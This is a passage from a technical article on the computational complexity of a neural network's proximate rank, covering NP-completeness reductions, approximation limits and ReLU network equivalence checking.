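- The squares of a variable tile can reach the boundary points on the lines where the variable occurs plain, or the one on the line where it occurs negated, but never points of both kinds.
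- The squares of a clause tile can reach all of its boundary points except one, and we can choose which one to leave out.

For a straight edge tile, three interior points in a row are enough. They lie 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 of the way across the tile from its left side, with the boundary points at 0 and 1. One square can't hold all three interior points, so we need two. If we group 1/2 with 3/4, the square that covers 1/4 can also cover the boundary point at 0. The other square can't cover the boundary point at 1, because that point is 1/2 away from the point at 1/2. If we group 1/4 with 1/2 instead, we can cover the boundary point at 1 but not the one at 0. The same three points also work for a variable with two occurrences or a clause with two literals. Where the line turns a corner, we only have to shift them slightly.

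Clauses with three literals need a different pattern. If the lines reach the tile at (0, 1/2), (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 0), we can put one interior point near each, at (1/4, 5/8), (3/4, 5/8) and (1/2, 1/4), and a fourth in the middle at (1/2, 1/2). The three outer points are too far apart to share squares, so the tile needs three squares, and the middle point has to share one with an outer point. The square that covers this pair can't reach the boundary point on that side, but the other two squares can each reach theirs.

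For a variable with three occurrences, we keep the three outer points and replace the middle point with two, at (7/16, 1/2) and (9/16, 1/2). We assume the variable occurs unnegated on the left and right and negated at the bottom. If both middle points join the bottom outer point, the left and right boundary points are within reach and the bottom one isn't. The bottom boundary point is within reach only if the outer point near it has a square to itself. The middle points must then join the left and right outer points, one each, because neither is close enough to the outer point on the far side. This puts the left and right boundary points out of reach.

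### How the tiles encode satisfiability

A truth value is encoded along a line of the graph by which tile covers each boundary point. If a literal is true, the variable tile covers the first boundary point on the literal's line. The first edge tile can then cover the boundary point on its far side, and so on along the line, until the last edge tile covers the boundary point next to the clause tile. If the literal is false, the first edge tile has to cover the point next to the variable tile, so it can't cover the one on its far side. The same happens at every edge tile along the line, so the clause tile has to cover the last boundary point.

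The squares of a clause tile can cover all but one of its boundary points, so they suffice exactly when at least one literal in the clause is true. A satisfying assignment therefore gives a cover that uses only the allowed squares.

For the converse, suppose r squares cover all the points, where r is the total allowance of all the tiles. Each tile needs its full allowance to cover its interior points, and no square covers interior points of two tiles. So every tile uses exactly its allowance, and no square is left over to cover only boundary points. At least one boundary point of each clause tile must therefore be covered by a square from the neighbouring tile. We follow the line of edge tiles from that point back to a variable tile whose squares cover the first boundary point on the line, and set the variable so that the corresponding literal is true. Two clauses cannot require opposite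 values of the same variable, because the squares of a variable tile don't cover boundary points for both of its literals. Variables not reached this way can take either value.

We can count the points for the formula above. Its graph fits on the grid with ten edge tiles:

| Type of tile | Tiles | Interior points in each | Squares for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Variable with two occurrences (x and z) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
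| Clause with two literals | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Variable with three occurrences (y) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Clause with three literals | 1 | 4 | 3 |

This makes 51 interior points. Each of the seven lines has one more boundary point than edge tiles, which adds 17, so there are 68 points to cover with 34 squares. The example that Farrugia-Roberts illustrates has the same totals and a half-width of 1/8.

At least 34 squares are needed here, because the interior points alone require that many. In general, the smallest number of squares is exactly r if the formula is satisfiable and at least r + 1 if it isn't. The two cases can therefore differ by a single square, which affects how well a fast algorithm can approximate this minimum.

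Complexity theorists already knew that covering problems like this one are hard. Kenneth Supowit proved in 1981 that the version with discs is NP-complete. In 1984 he and Nimrod Megiddo proved NP-hardness for a version that measures distance as the sum of the differences in the two coordinates, which is the problem with squares turned by 45 degrees. Farrugia-Roberts's proof is similar but simpler, because it starts from more restricted formulas, and its connection to neural networks is new.

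### Turning points into hidden units

The last step gives each point its own hidden unit, with the point's horizontal coordinate as the incoming weight and its vertical coordinate as the bias. Merging several units means moving their points to a common position. No coordinate may move by more than ε, so the units can be merged exactly when one square of half-width ε contains all their points.

The proof must also rule out the three ways besides merging that Sussmann's theorem allows the rank to be lowered. To do this, Farrugia-Roberts first shifts the whole pattern of points so that the smallest horizontal and vertical coordinates are both 2ε. The construction also sets every outgoing weight to 2ε and the output bias to 0.

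For example, suppose the points are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 3), with ε = 1. The shift moves them to (2, 2), (4, 2) and (7, 5), so the units are (2, 2, 2), (2, 4, 2) and (2, 7, 5). A square centred at (3, 2) covers the first two points. Moving their units to (2, 3, 2) changes each incoming weight by 1 and lets the units merge, so the proximate rank is at most 2. It can't be 1, because (4, 2) and (7, 5) differ by 3 in each coordinate and no square of half-width 1 contains both.

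If r squares cover the points, we can assign each point to a square that contains it and move its unit to the centre of that square without changing the outgoing weights. No entry changes by more than ε, and the new parameter has at most r different pairs of incoming weight and bias. Its rank is therefore at most r, so the proximate rank of the original parameter is also at most r.

Now suppose the proximate rank is at most r. Then some parameter u within ε of the original has rank at most r. Every incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight in u is at least ε, since each started at 2ε or more. This has three consequences:

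- No unit in u is constant, because no incoming weight is zero.
- No two units in u are opposite, because all incoming weights are positive.
- No merged group in u cancels, because m outgoing weights of at least ε add up to at least mε.

The lossless compression algorithm can only merge identical units in u, so the rank of u is the number of different pairs (b, c) in it. There are at most r such pairs, and each shifted point lies within ε of one of them, so squares centred on these pairs cover the shifted points. Shifting the squares back gives a cover of the original points.

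The completed reduction turns the formula above into a network with 68 hidden units, each with outgoing weight 1/4. Because the formula is satisfiable, the network's proximate rank at radius 1/8 is 34. An unsatisfiable formula with the same tiles would give a proximate rank of at least 35.

The problem is hard even without extreme values or numbers with many digits. In the networks used in this reduction, all weights are positive, all outgoing weights are equal, and, with the tiles described above, every coordinate is a multiple of 1/16. The problem remains hard with several inputs, because we can give each unit the same two numbers as before and set its other incoming weights to zero.

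### Choosing which units cancel

The construction above prevents cancellation by design. Farrugia-Roberts gives a second reduction in which grouping the units is easy but choosing which of them should cancel is hard. It uses networks whose hidden units have no biases, so each unit is a pair (a, b) and merging depends on a single number.

Covering points on a line with as few intervals of length 2ε as possible is easy. A greedy algorithm sorts the points from left to right, starts an interval at the leftmost one, discards every point in that interval, and repeats with the points that remain. For the points 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9 with ε = 1, the intervals start at 1, 4 and 9. No cover can use fewer intervals, because the starting points are more than 2ε apart and each needs its own interval. Sorting takes the most time, so the running time for h points grows as h log h. In a network without biases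 whose incoming and outgoing weights are all greater than ε, units cannot cancel or become constant, so this algorithm gives the exact proximate rank.

Once outgoing weights can have either sign, the problem is NP-complete again. The reduction starts from a version of the subset-sum problem, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. Given a list of n positive and negative integers, is there a way to choose some of them, but not all, so that the chosen ones add up to zero? The usual form of the problem asks whether some of a list of positive integers add up to a target T, and appending −T to the list turns one into the other. (If the whole list adds up to T, the answer is "yes" at once.)

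The network has n² hidden units in n blocks of n. Block i has incoming weights spaced evenly from 2i − 1 to 2i. Its outgoing weights are the integers from the list, each multiplied by n, in cyclic order starting with the i-th. The radius is

ε = (n − 2) / (2(n − 1)),

so an interval of length 2ε can hold n − 1 neighbouring incoming weights in a block but not all n, and it can never reach from one block into another. The question is whether the proximate rank is at most 2n − 1.

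Each block needs at least two merged units because its first and last incoming weights are too far apart to merge. Two are always enough, so the smallest total for the n blocks without cancellation is 2n. Reducing the total to 2n − 1 requires at least one merged unit to cancel.

In the preprint's example the list is −3, −4, 1, −5, 2, so there are 25 hidden units, the radius is 3/8 and the threshold is 9. The numbers −3, 1 and 2 add up to zero. The third block starts its cycle at the third number, and its units are:

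| Incoming weight | 5 | 5.25 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from the list | 1 | −5 | 2 | −3 | −4 |
| Outgoing weight | 5 | −25 | 10 | −15 | −20 |

The units at 5, 5.5 and 5.75 span exactly 2ε = 0.75. We can move them all to 5.375, where their outgoing weights add up to 5 + 10 − 15 = 0. The units at 5.25 and 6 also span 0.75, so we can merge them at 5.625. This block then needs one unit and the other four blocks need two each, for a total of 9 units.

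The blocks repeat the list in every cyclic order so that at least one block starts with a chosen number and ends with one we did not choose. Such a block exists because, going round the cycle, some chosen number must follow an unchosen one, and one of the blocks starts with that chosen number. In this block, the chosen units exclude the last unit and the others exclude the first, so each group spans at most 2ε.

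Conversely, if the proximate rank is at most 2n − 1, at least one block ends with fewer than two units, so a merged set of m units in it must have cancelled. This set can't be the whole block, so m is less than n. Changing each outgoing weight by at most ε can cancel the set only if its original total is at most mε in absolute value, and mε is less than n because ε is less than 1/2. The total is n times the sum of the corresponding integers, so that sum is less than 1 in absolute value. Since the sum is an integer, it must be zero.

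This reduction is weaker than the one from point covering in that it only shows the problem is hard for networks whose outgoing weights have many digits. A standard method solves subset-sum problems quickly when the integers are small, by building a table of all possible totals, so the hard instances need integers, and therefore outgoing weights, with many digits. The reduction does show, however, that a perfect method for grouping units would not be enough to compute the proximate rank.

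### Checking a "yes" answer

It remains to show that the problem is in NP. Farrugia-Roberts uses a grouping of the units as the certificate for a "yes" answer. The nearby parameter of rank at most r is a more obvious certificate, but its entries are real numbers that might take unlimited space to write exactly.

The preprint's certificate divides the units whose incoming weight is greater than ε in absolute value into groups. After sign changes that make these incoming weights positive, the grouping must meet two conditions. Within each group, the incoming weights must differ by at most 2ε, as must the biases, and at most r groups may have a total outgoing weight greater than ε times the number of units in the group.

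Some "yes" instances have no such certificate. One is the network in the preprint's Example C.2 with the units (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0). These units can cancel at radius 1, so the network's proximate rank there is 0 and the answer for r = 0 is "yes". But the certificate can only group units with an incoming weight above 1, which leaves (2, 2, 0) in a group of its own. This group's total outgoing weight is 2, which is more than 1, so the group remains, but r = 0 allows none. Neither this objection nor the repair below comes from the preprint.

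The mistake is in the step that gets the grouping by running the lossless compression algorithm on the nearby parameter. A unit whose incoming weight was at most ε in the original network may have a nonzero incoming weight in the nearby parameter, so it can belong to a group and help cancel that group. The preprint's certificate assumes that such a unit is always removed as a constant.

A smaller error is in the condition on outgoing weights, which should use the absolute value of the total, as the greedy algorithm does. As printed, it would accept a network with the single unit (−5, 5, 0) for r = 0 at radius 1, although the proximate rank of that network is 1.

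Both problems disappear if the certificate describes the whole compression. It should specify:

- which units become constants;
- how the remaining units divide into groups;
- a sign, plus or minus, for each of these remaining units;
- which groups cancel, leaving at most r that don't.

This information also identifies one of the flat pieces that make up the set of low-rank parameters. It consists only of labels and signs, so it is short no matter how many digits the weights have.

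To check the certificate, we test whether some parameter u within ε of the original fits the description. The constant units in u must have zero incoming weights. Within each group, incoming weights and biases must agree after we multiply them by the signs. In each cancelling group, the outgoing weights multiplied by the signs must sum to zero. These conditions are linear equations in the entries of u, and staying within ε of the original adds linear inequalities. Linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether such a system has a solution, provided the weights and the radius are rational, as they are in a computer.

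In this case we don't even need a linear programming solver, because no equation involves both outgoing weights and other entries, and each group has its own equations. A solution exists exactly when three tests succeed:

1. Every constant unit has an original incoming weight of at most ε in absolute value.
2. Within each group, the original incoming weights, multiplied by their signs, differ by at most 2ε, and so do the biases.
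3. In each cancelling group of m units, the original outgoing weights, multiplied by their signs, have a total of at most mε in absolute value.

If the proximate rank is at most r, there is a nearby parameter of rank at most r, and lossless compression of it produces a certificate that passes. Conversely, if a certificate passes, some parameter u fits the description. Deleting u's constant units, merging its groups and dropping those that cancel leaves at most r units. The rank of u is therefore at most r, and so is the proximate rank of the original parameter.

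In the certificate for Example C.2, both units are in one group, both have a plus sign, and the group is marked as cancelling. The incoming weights 2 and 0 differ by 2, which is 2ε. The total outgoing weight is also 2, which is ε times the number of units. No group remains, so the proximate rank is 0.

The certificate must include the signs because a unit's small incoming weight can move to either side of zero. If the extra unit in the example were (2, 0, 0), the total with two plus signs would be 4 and the group could not cancel. With a minus sign for the extra unit, the total would be 0, and moving the units to (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) would make them cancel.

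For networks with several inputs, the certificate needs to state signs explicitly even when no unit has a small incoming weight vector. The sign rule for these networks takes a unit's sign from the first nonzero entry of its incoming vector. Take two units with incoming vectors (0.5, 5) and (−0.5, 5) and equal biases. At radius 1 we can move both vectors to (0, 5) and merge the units, but the sign rule turns the second vector into (0.5, −5), which is far from the first. A certificate that states the signs can give both units a plus sign.

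These corrections don't affect the hardness proof, because in both reductions every incoming weight is greater than ε, so no unit can become a constant or change sign. With the repaired certificate, the problem is also in NP, so the theorem holds as Farrugia-Roberts states it.

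## How well proximate rank can be approximated

Approximation algorithms are usually judged by a ratio. A guarantee of 2, for example, means that the algorithm never returns more than twice the true minimum. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm has any guarantee of this kind for the proximate rank, because units can cancel as well as be grouped. Grouping alone amounts to covering points with squares, and fast algorithms for it have very good guarantees when the network has one input.

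### Covering points by shifting a grid

Suppose we want to cover h points in the plane with as few squares of side D as possible, where D = 2ε. In 1985 Hochbaum and Maass, in *Approximation Schemes for Covering and Packing Problems in Image Processing and VLSI*, described a method that gets as close to the minimum as we like. It cuts the plane into cells small enough to search exhaustively, and tries several positions for the cuts:

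1. Choose a whole number ℓ and cut the plane into vertical strips of width ℓD. There are ℓ ways to place the cuts, each a distance D to the right of the one before.
2. Cut each strip into square cells of side ℓD, again in ℓ ways.
3. Find the smallest cover of the points in each cell by trying all the possibilities.
4. For each strip, keep the cells that need the fewest squares in total. Then keep the placement of strips with the smallest total.

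The search in step 3 is finite because ℓ² squares always cover a cell and we only need to try finitely many positions for each square. We can slide any square right and then up until its left and bottom sides each touch a point, without losing any point it covers. This leaves at most h² positions for each square and at most h^(2ℓ²) arrangements for the cell.

The guarantee comes from counting the squares that the cuts break. Suppose the best cover has 40 squares and ℓ = 4. Each square is only D wide, so the vertical cuts separate its points in at most one of the four placements. The four placements therefore break at most 40 squares in total, so at least one placement breaks at most 10. Using each of those squares once in each of the two strips it straddles adds at most 10 squares, so 50 are enough to cover all the strips separately. With the best placement, cutting in one direction multiplies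 the number of squares by at most 1 + 1/ℓ, and cutting in both directions by at most (1 + 1/ℓ)².

| ℓ | Guarantee | Running time grows as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | h³ |
| 2 | 2.25 | h⁹ |
| 5 | 1.44 | h⁵¹ |
| 10 | 1.21 | h²⁰¹ |
| 21 | 1.10 | h⁸⁸³ |

Complexity theorists call such a family of algorithms a polynomial-time approximation scheme. The running time is polynomial for any fixed ℓ, but the exponent rises steeply as the guarantee improves. Hochbaum and Maass note that, unless P = NP, no scheme for this problem has a running time that is also polynomial in 1 divided by the allowed error.

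In the 68-point example from the NP-completeness proof, the answer to the satisfiability problem depends on whether the points need 34 squares or 35, so we would need a guarantee below 35/34. This requires ℓ = 69, which makes each cell a little over 17 tiles wide. The whole pattern has only 16 tiles, so a single cell could contain all of it, and the method would be no better than exhaustive search.

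The scheme is still used as a theoretical tool, for example as a subroutine in *Geometric Burning Under $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ Metrics, and Beyond* (2026). *Automatically Creating Design Models from 3D Anthropometry Data* (2011), which applies covering to body measurements, describes the scheme as practical only for few points in low dimensions. It also presents a greedy method that repeatedly picks the box covering the most uncovered points.

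### Cheap guarantees for one input

For a network with one input and h hidden units, we can approximate the minimum to within a factor of two in time that grows as h log h. Each hidden unit is a point whose coordinates are its incoming weight and its bias, and the task is to cover these points with as few squares of side 2ε as possible. We divide the plane into bands of biases 2ε wide and cover each band separately. Biases within a band differ by at most 2ε, so only the incoming weights matter, and the left-to-right algorithm for covering points on a line finds the smallest cover for that band. Each square in the best overall cover reaches into at most two bands, so covering the bands separately takes at most twice as many squares.

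Farrugia-Roberts's greedy grouping has a guarantee too, though the preprint doesn't state one. It uses at most four times as many groups as the best cover has squares. Any two units that start groups differ by more than ε in incoming weight or bias. If we divide each square of the best cover, which has side 2ε, into quarters, each quarter can contain at most one such unit, so each square contains at most four.

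The greedy algorithm can return four times the true proximate rank. For example, when ε = 1 and four units with outgoing weight 2 have incoming weights and biases (2, 2), (4, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 4), the algorithm puts each unit in its own group and returns 4. Cutting into bands, with a cut at bias 4, gives 2. The true proximate rank is 1, because all four units can move to (3, 3).

These guarantees apply to the proximate rank only when merging is the only way to remove units. This holds if, after the sign changes that make incoming weights positive, every incoming and outgoing weight is greater than ε. Trained networks generally have outgoing weights of both signs, so the outgoing weights of merged units may cancel.

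### Cancellation removes the guarantee

The following argument, which is not in the preprint, shows that cancellation rules out any approximation guarantee for the proximate rank. It starts from the partition problem, which is to decide whether positive integers x₁, …, xₙ with an even sum s can be split into two sets that each add up to s/2. Like the closely related subset-sum problem, this problem is NP-complete.

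Choose a number N greater than (n + 2)ε and build a network with n + 2 hidden units, all with bias zero:

- one unit has incoming weight 2ε and outgoing weight −Ns/2;
- for each integer xₖ, one unit has incoming weight 4ε and outgoing weight N·xₖ;
- one unit has incoming weight 6ε and outgoing weight −Ns/2.

We'll call these the left unit, the middle units and the right unit. The left unit's incoming weight can rise to at most 3ε and the right unit's can fall to no less than 5ε, so these two units can't merge. Each middle unit can merge with either one. No incoming weight can reach zero or change sign, so only merging or cancelling units can lower the rank.

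If the integers can be split into two sets with equal sums, we move the middle units for one set to 3ε, where they merge with the left unit. Their outgoing weights add up to Ns/2, which cancels the left unit's −Ns/2. The units for the other set cancel the right unit at 5ε in the same way. No units remain, so the proximate rank is 0.

Now suppose the proximate rank is 0, so that every group cancels. Changing the outgoing weights can shift a group's total by at most (n + 1)ε, which is less than N. A group of middle units alone has a total of at least N, so it can't cancel. Every middle unit must therefore be grouped with the left or the right unit. The total for the left unit's group is N times the difference between the sum of its integers and s/2. This difference is a whole number, so it must be zero for the group to cancel, which means the integers add up to exactly s/2.

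When there is no equal split, the proximate rank is 2. Merging all the middle units with the left unit leaves two groups. We can't reduce this further, because if either outer group cancelled, its integers would add up to s/2 and so would the remaining integers, which would be an equal split.

For example, let ε = 1 and N = 6. The integers 1, 2 and 3 give three middle units with outgoing weights 6, 12 and 18, and two outer units with outgoing weights of −18 each. The units with weights 6 and 12 cancel the left unit and the unit with weight 18 cancels the right unit, so the proximate rank is 0. The integers 1, 1 and 4 have the same sum but can't be divided into two groups with equal sums, so the proximate rank is 2. Farrugia-Roberts's greedy algorithm returns 3 in both cases.

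Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always return an upper bound within a finite factor of the proximate rank, even a factor of a million. Such an algorithm would have to return 0 whenever the proximate rank is 0 and at least 2 whenever it is 2, so it would solve the partition problem.

The argument can be extended to networks whose proximate rank is never zero, so it doesn't depend on the fact that any multiple of zero is zero. We put t copies of the network side by side, with each copy's incoming weights 8ε higher than the previous copy's, so that units from different copies can't merge. We then add one more unit with outgoing weight 2ε and an incoming weight 4ε above the highest so far. This unit can neither merge nor cancel. The proximate rank is then 1 if the integers split equally and 2t + 1 if they don't.

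Since t can be any fixed power of n, the ratio between the two cases can grow almost as fast as the number of hidden units, h. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of h^(1−δ) for any fixed δ > 0, even for networks whose proximate rank is at least 1. For these networks, returning h without looking at the weights already guarantees a factor of h. The copies also rule out a guarantee of coming within any fixed number of units of the true value, such as 100.

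All biases in this construction are zero, and the middle units all have the same incoming weight. Grouping is therefore trivial if we ignore cancellation, and the only difficulty is deciding which units should cancel.

Like the subset-sum reduction, the construction needs outgoing weights with many digits, because dynamic programming solves the partition problem quickly when the integers are small. The method keeps a table of possible totals. For 100 integers below 1,000, the table has fewer than 100,000 entries, and updating it once per integer takes at most about 10 million steps in total. For 100 integers of 30 digits each, the table could be far too large to store.

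The size of the outgoing weights relative to the radius ε matters here, because differences much smaller than ε rarely affect whether a group cancels. With outgoing weights around 0.1 and a radius of 0.0001, the ratio is 1,000, so only about three digits matter. Trained networks are therefore unlikely to contain the hardest instances of this kind at ordinary radii. Their proximate rank may still be hard to compute, because the reduction from covering points uses only short numbers. Neither argument shows whether a fast algorithm with a good guarantee exists for networks with one input and short weights.

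### Networks with many inputs

Even the guarantees for grouping stop being useful in a network with many inputs. A hidden unit with p incoming weights and a bias is a point in d = p + 1 dimensions, so the squares become d-dimensional cubes. The guarantee of Hochbaum and Maass becomes (1 + 1/ℓ)^d, and a single cell may need ℓ^d cubes. According to *Automatically Creating Design Models from 3D Anthropometry Data*, the running time grows as ℓ^d·h^(2ℓ^d + 1).

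For images of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 785. To guarantee a factor of 2, we would need ℓ to be more than 1,100, and 1,100^785 has over 2,000 digits. Greedy grouping is only guaranteed to be within a factor of 2^785, which is useless because leaving all the units separate is never off by more than a factor of h.

Points in a high-dimensional space often lie close to a set of much lower dimension, and *Algorithmic interpretations of fractal dimension* (2017) uses this. The running time of its covering scheme includes a power of the number of points, and the exponent depends mainly on δ, the dimension that the points effectively fill. But the running time also includes a factor of ℓ^(d+δ), and the approximation guarantee is 1 + d/ℓ. With d = 785, a guarantee of 2 requires ℓ = 785, so this factor alone is more than 785^785.

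A deeper obstacle is that finding the best grouping of units means dividing a graph into as few cliques as possible, where a clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. Each unit is a node, and a line joins two units if their biases and each pair of corresponding incoming weights differ by at most 2ε. A set of units can merge if and only if it is a clique.

With one input, only certain graphs can occur. For instance, no unit can be close to five others that are all far from one another. The neighbours of a unit lie in a square of side 4ε, so at least two of any five neighbours are in the same quarter of the square and are therefore close to each other.

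With enough inputs, every graph can occur. Given any graph with h nodes, we represent each node by a point with h coordinates, one for each node in the graph. In the coordinate for node v, v has the value 1, the nodes joined to v have the value 2, and all other nodes have the value 3. Two joined nodes then differ by at most 1 in every coordinate, while two nodes that aren't joined differ by 2 in each other's coordinates. With ε = 1/2, the graph of these points is therefore the original graph.

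A graph's cubicity is the smallest number of dimensions in which this is possible. Fred Roberts introduced cubicity in 1969 and showed that it is never more than 2h/3. A network that reads 28 by 28 pixel images can therefore produce every possible graph on up to 1,177 hidden units.

Sparse graphs need far fewer dimensions. In *Representing graphs as the intersection of axis-parallel cubes*, Chandran, Francis and Sivadasan proved that 4(Δ + 1)·ln h dimensions, rounded up, are enough for a graph of h nodes if no node has more than Δ neighbours. For 1,000 nodes with at most three neighbours each, this comes to 111. But approximation is also easier on sparse graphs. No clique has more than Δ + 1 nodes, so leaving every unit in its own group uses at most Δ + 1 times as many groups as the best grouping.

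For graphs in general, the smallest number of cliques into which the nodes can be divided is extremely hard to approximate. If we reverse the graph, joining exactly the pairs that were not joined before, each clique becomes a set in which no two nodes are joined. The problem is then to colour the nodes with as few colours as possible so that joined nodes get different colours. Building on earlier work by Håstad and by Feige and Kilian, *Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number* (2007) proves that approximating this number of colours within a factor of h^(1−δ), where h is the number of nodes, is NP-hard for any δ > 0.

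To apply this to networks, we use the coordinates above as incoming weights and biases and set every outgoing weight to 1. With ε = 1/2, no unit can become constant, change sign or cancel, so the proximate rank equals the smallest number of cliques. This gives the same limit on approximation as cancellation does, but here the weights and biases are all 1, 2 or 3, apart from an output bias of 0. The argument instead requires that the number of inputs be allowed to grow with the number of hidden units. If the number of inputs is fixed, the shifting method still provides an approximation scheme for grouping.

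### Typical networks and exact solvers

Farrugia-Roberts's warning that worst cases may be rare in practice applies equally to these limits on approximation. The preprint gives k-means clustering and satisfiability itself as precedents. For k-means, it cites *Clustering is difficult only when it does not matter*, a 2012 paper by Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Michael Saks. For satisfiability, it cites a 1991 paper by Peter Cheeseman and colleagues to show that the problem has both easy and hard instances.

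The comparison with k-means is more convincing for grouping than for cancellation. In k-means clustering, putting a centre slightly out of place makes the result slightly worse. But cancellation is all or nothing, so in the partition construction, one unit in the wrong group is enough to change the result from 0 to 2.

Suppose a network has one input and every incoming weight is greater than ε in absolute value. We make the incoming weights positive, then draw the graph of nearby units. If the graph falls into separate pieces, no merged group can include units from two of them. The instance is then easier, because we can solve each piece on its own and add up the results.

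Within a piece of m units, dynamic programming over all subsets finds the best combination of merging and cancelling in about 3^m steps. For 15 units, this is about 14 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. It is therefore feasible to compute the exact proximate rank of a network with thousands of hidden units if no piece has many more than 15. The hard instances are hard partly because their pieces are large. In the satisfiability example, all 68 units form a single piece.

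The size of the pieces depends on the radius. At a very small radius, almost every unit is a piece by itself, and the proximate rank is easy to compute but close to the full number of units. As the radius grows, more units can merge, but the pieces also join into larger ones. The calculation is useful only if some intermediate radius lets many units merge while the pieces stay small. Condensation, the tendency of units to gather into groups during training, would help if the groups were tight and far apart. If each group is at most ε across in both incoming weight and bias, and different groups are more than 2ε apart, even the greedy algorithm finds the best grouping, whatever the order of the units. The groups may still be too large to check every possible cancellation.

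For larger pieces, we could use a general integer programming solver, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Yes-or-no variables would record which group each unit joins and which groups cancel, and the remaining conditions are linear. Unlike the greedy algorithm, such solvers usually report a lower bound on what any solution could achieve, along with the best solution so far. If the best solution matches the bound, the answer is exact, and if we stop the solver early, we still know how far off the answer could be.

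Farrugia-Roberts's preprint is theoretical and includes no tests of solvers or heuristics on trained networks. Farrugia-Roberts presents the greedy algorithm as a baseline for later work to improve on, and notes that even a loose upper bound is useful as a one-sided test, since a low bound proves that the network is near a low-rank parameter.

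## The cost of other exact measures: smallest equivalent network and linear regions

Proximate rank is an unusual measure, so it could be hard to compute only because of how it is defined. To test this, we can look at two better-known measures, the size of the smallest network that computes the same function and the number of pieces on which that function is linear. Most results about them concern networks with the ReLU activation, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. As long as the same units stay active, the network's output is an affine function of its input (a weighted sum plus a constant), so the whole function consists of finitely many affine pieces.

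### Deciding whether two networks are equivalent

To replace a network with a smaller one without loss, we have to know that both compute the same function. We can combine the two into a single network that computes the difference between their outputs. The original two are equivalent exactly when this combined network outputs zero on every input.

For one hidden layer, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give a polynomial-time test. The function can bend only where a unit switches between active and inactive, which is a point for one input, a line for two, and a hyperplane in general. We group the units by hyperplane and check whether the bends in each group add up to zero. If every group's bends do, the function is affine, and with n inputs its values at n + 1 suitable points determine whether it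 is zero everywhere.

With one input, a unit a·ReLU(bx + c) raises the slope by a·|b| at x = −c/b. Consider the earlier example of four units that compute a constant:

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = 1.

The bends at −1 are 1 and −1, and those at 0 are −1 and 1. The bends at each point sum to zero, so this test detects a redundancy that comparing units in pairs would miss.

With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete. It lies in coNP because whenever two networks differ, there is a short certificate that proves it. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) uses a certificate that lists the linear piece on which each unit operates, together with the output that differs. For two networks with 50 ReLU units each, the list has 100 entries, each "active" or "inactive". The more obvious certificate is an input on which the outputs differ, but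 using it would require showing that such an input can be written without too many digits.

Once we have the list, every unit's value is a known affine function of the input. We can then write linear inequalities requiring each unit to be on its listed piece and the chosen outputs to differ. Linear programming decides in polynomial time whether any input satisfies them all. Without the list, we might have to try 2^100 combinations. The method works for any piecewise linear activation but not for tanh, whose values a computer generally can't represent exactly.

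Wurm also proved that the problem is coNP-hard, and Stargalla and colleagues showed that two hidden layers are enough. Their reduction starts from a formula with n variables and m clauses. The network has one real input per variable, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false, and computes

f(x) = max(0, ε − D(x) − total penalty), with ε = 1/(n + 1).

Here D(x) is the sum of each input's distance to the nearer of 0 and 1. Each clause contributes a penalty of max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of its literals, with a variable counted as xᵢ and its negation as 1 − xᵢ.

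At a satisfying assignment, D and all the penalties are zero, so f equals ε. Suppose instead that the formula is unsatisfiable. Where D(x) is at least ε, f is zero. Where D(x) is less than ε, the nearest point with all coordinates 0 or 1 violates some clause. The penalty for that clause is 1 at that point and falls by at most D(x) between that point and x, so at x it is still more than 1 − ε, which is at least ε, and f is again zero. The network therefore computes the zero function exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

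The term D rules out values such as 1/2, which are neither true nor false. The clauses (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y) and (not x or not y) can't all be true, but at x = y = 1/2 the literals in each clause add up to 1, so without D there would be no penalty.

The first hidden layer has 4n + m units and the second has one. For the three-clause formula in the proof about proximate rank, the network has 16 hidden units in total, and f is 1/4 at x = 0, y = z = 1. All the weights are 0, ±1 or ±2, so the hardness doesn't depend on weights with many digits.

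These are again worst-case results. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes a polynomial-time equivalence test for networks with two hidden layers that works when the architecture has a bottleneck, which restricts the layer widths, and the weights are generic, meaning that they avoid special coincidences. The problem is coNP-hard without the bottleneck assumption, and hard cases remain within bottleneck architectures if the weights can be non-generic.

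Allowing a small tolerance doesn't make the worst case easier. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that it is coNP-complete to decide whether two networks' outputs stay within a given distance of each other on a given set of inputs. Their exact algorithm passes whole sets of inputs through both networks and splits a set whenever a unit is active on only part of it. The first version took about 15 hours (54,390 seconds) on nine benchmark instances.

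Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) translated the question of whether two networks are equivalent into logical constraints for general-purpose solvers (*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*). The solvers could not handle networks of the size commonly used to recognise handwritten digits.

### The smallest equivalent network

*On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks* (Dereich and Kassing, 2021) proves that if a function computed by a ReLU network with one hidden layer bends along n different hyperplanes, the smallest such network that computes it has n, n + 1 or n + 2 hidden units. Each hyperplane needs at least one unit, and any extra units correct a leftover linear term.

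Suppose a function of one input has slopes −8, −5, 0 and 6, with bends at 1, 2 and 3. The slope rises by 3, 5 and 6 at these points. A unit can produce its bend while being active either to the right of the point or to the left. On the far left, a unit active to the right adds nothing to the slope, and one active to the left contributes minus the size of its bend. Since −8 = −(3 + 5), three units are enough:

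3·ReLU(1 − x) + 5·ReLU(2 − x) + 6·ReLU(x − 3),

plus an output bias. If every slope were higher by 1, the slope on the far left would be −7. No selection from 3, 5 and 6 adds up to 7, so the function would need a fourth unit.

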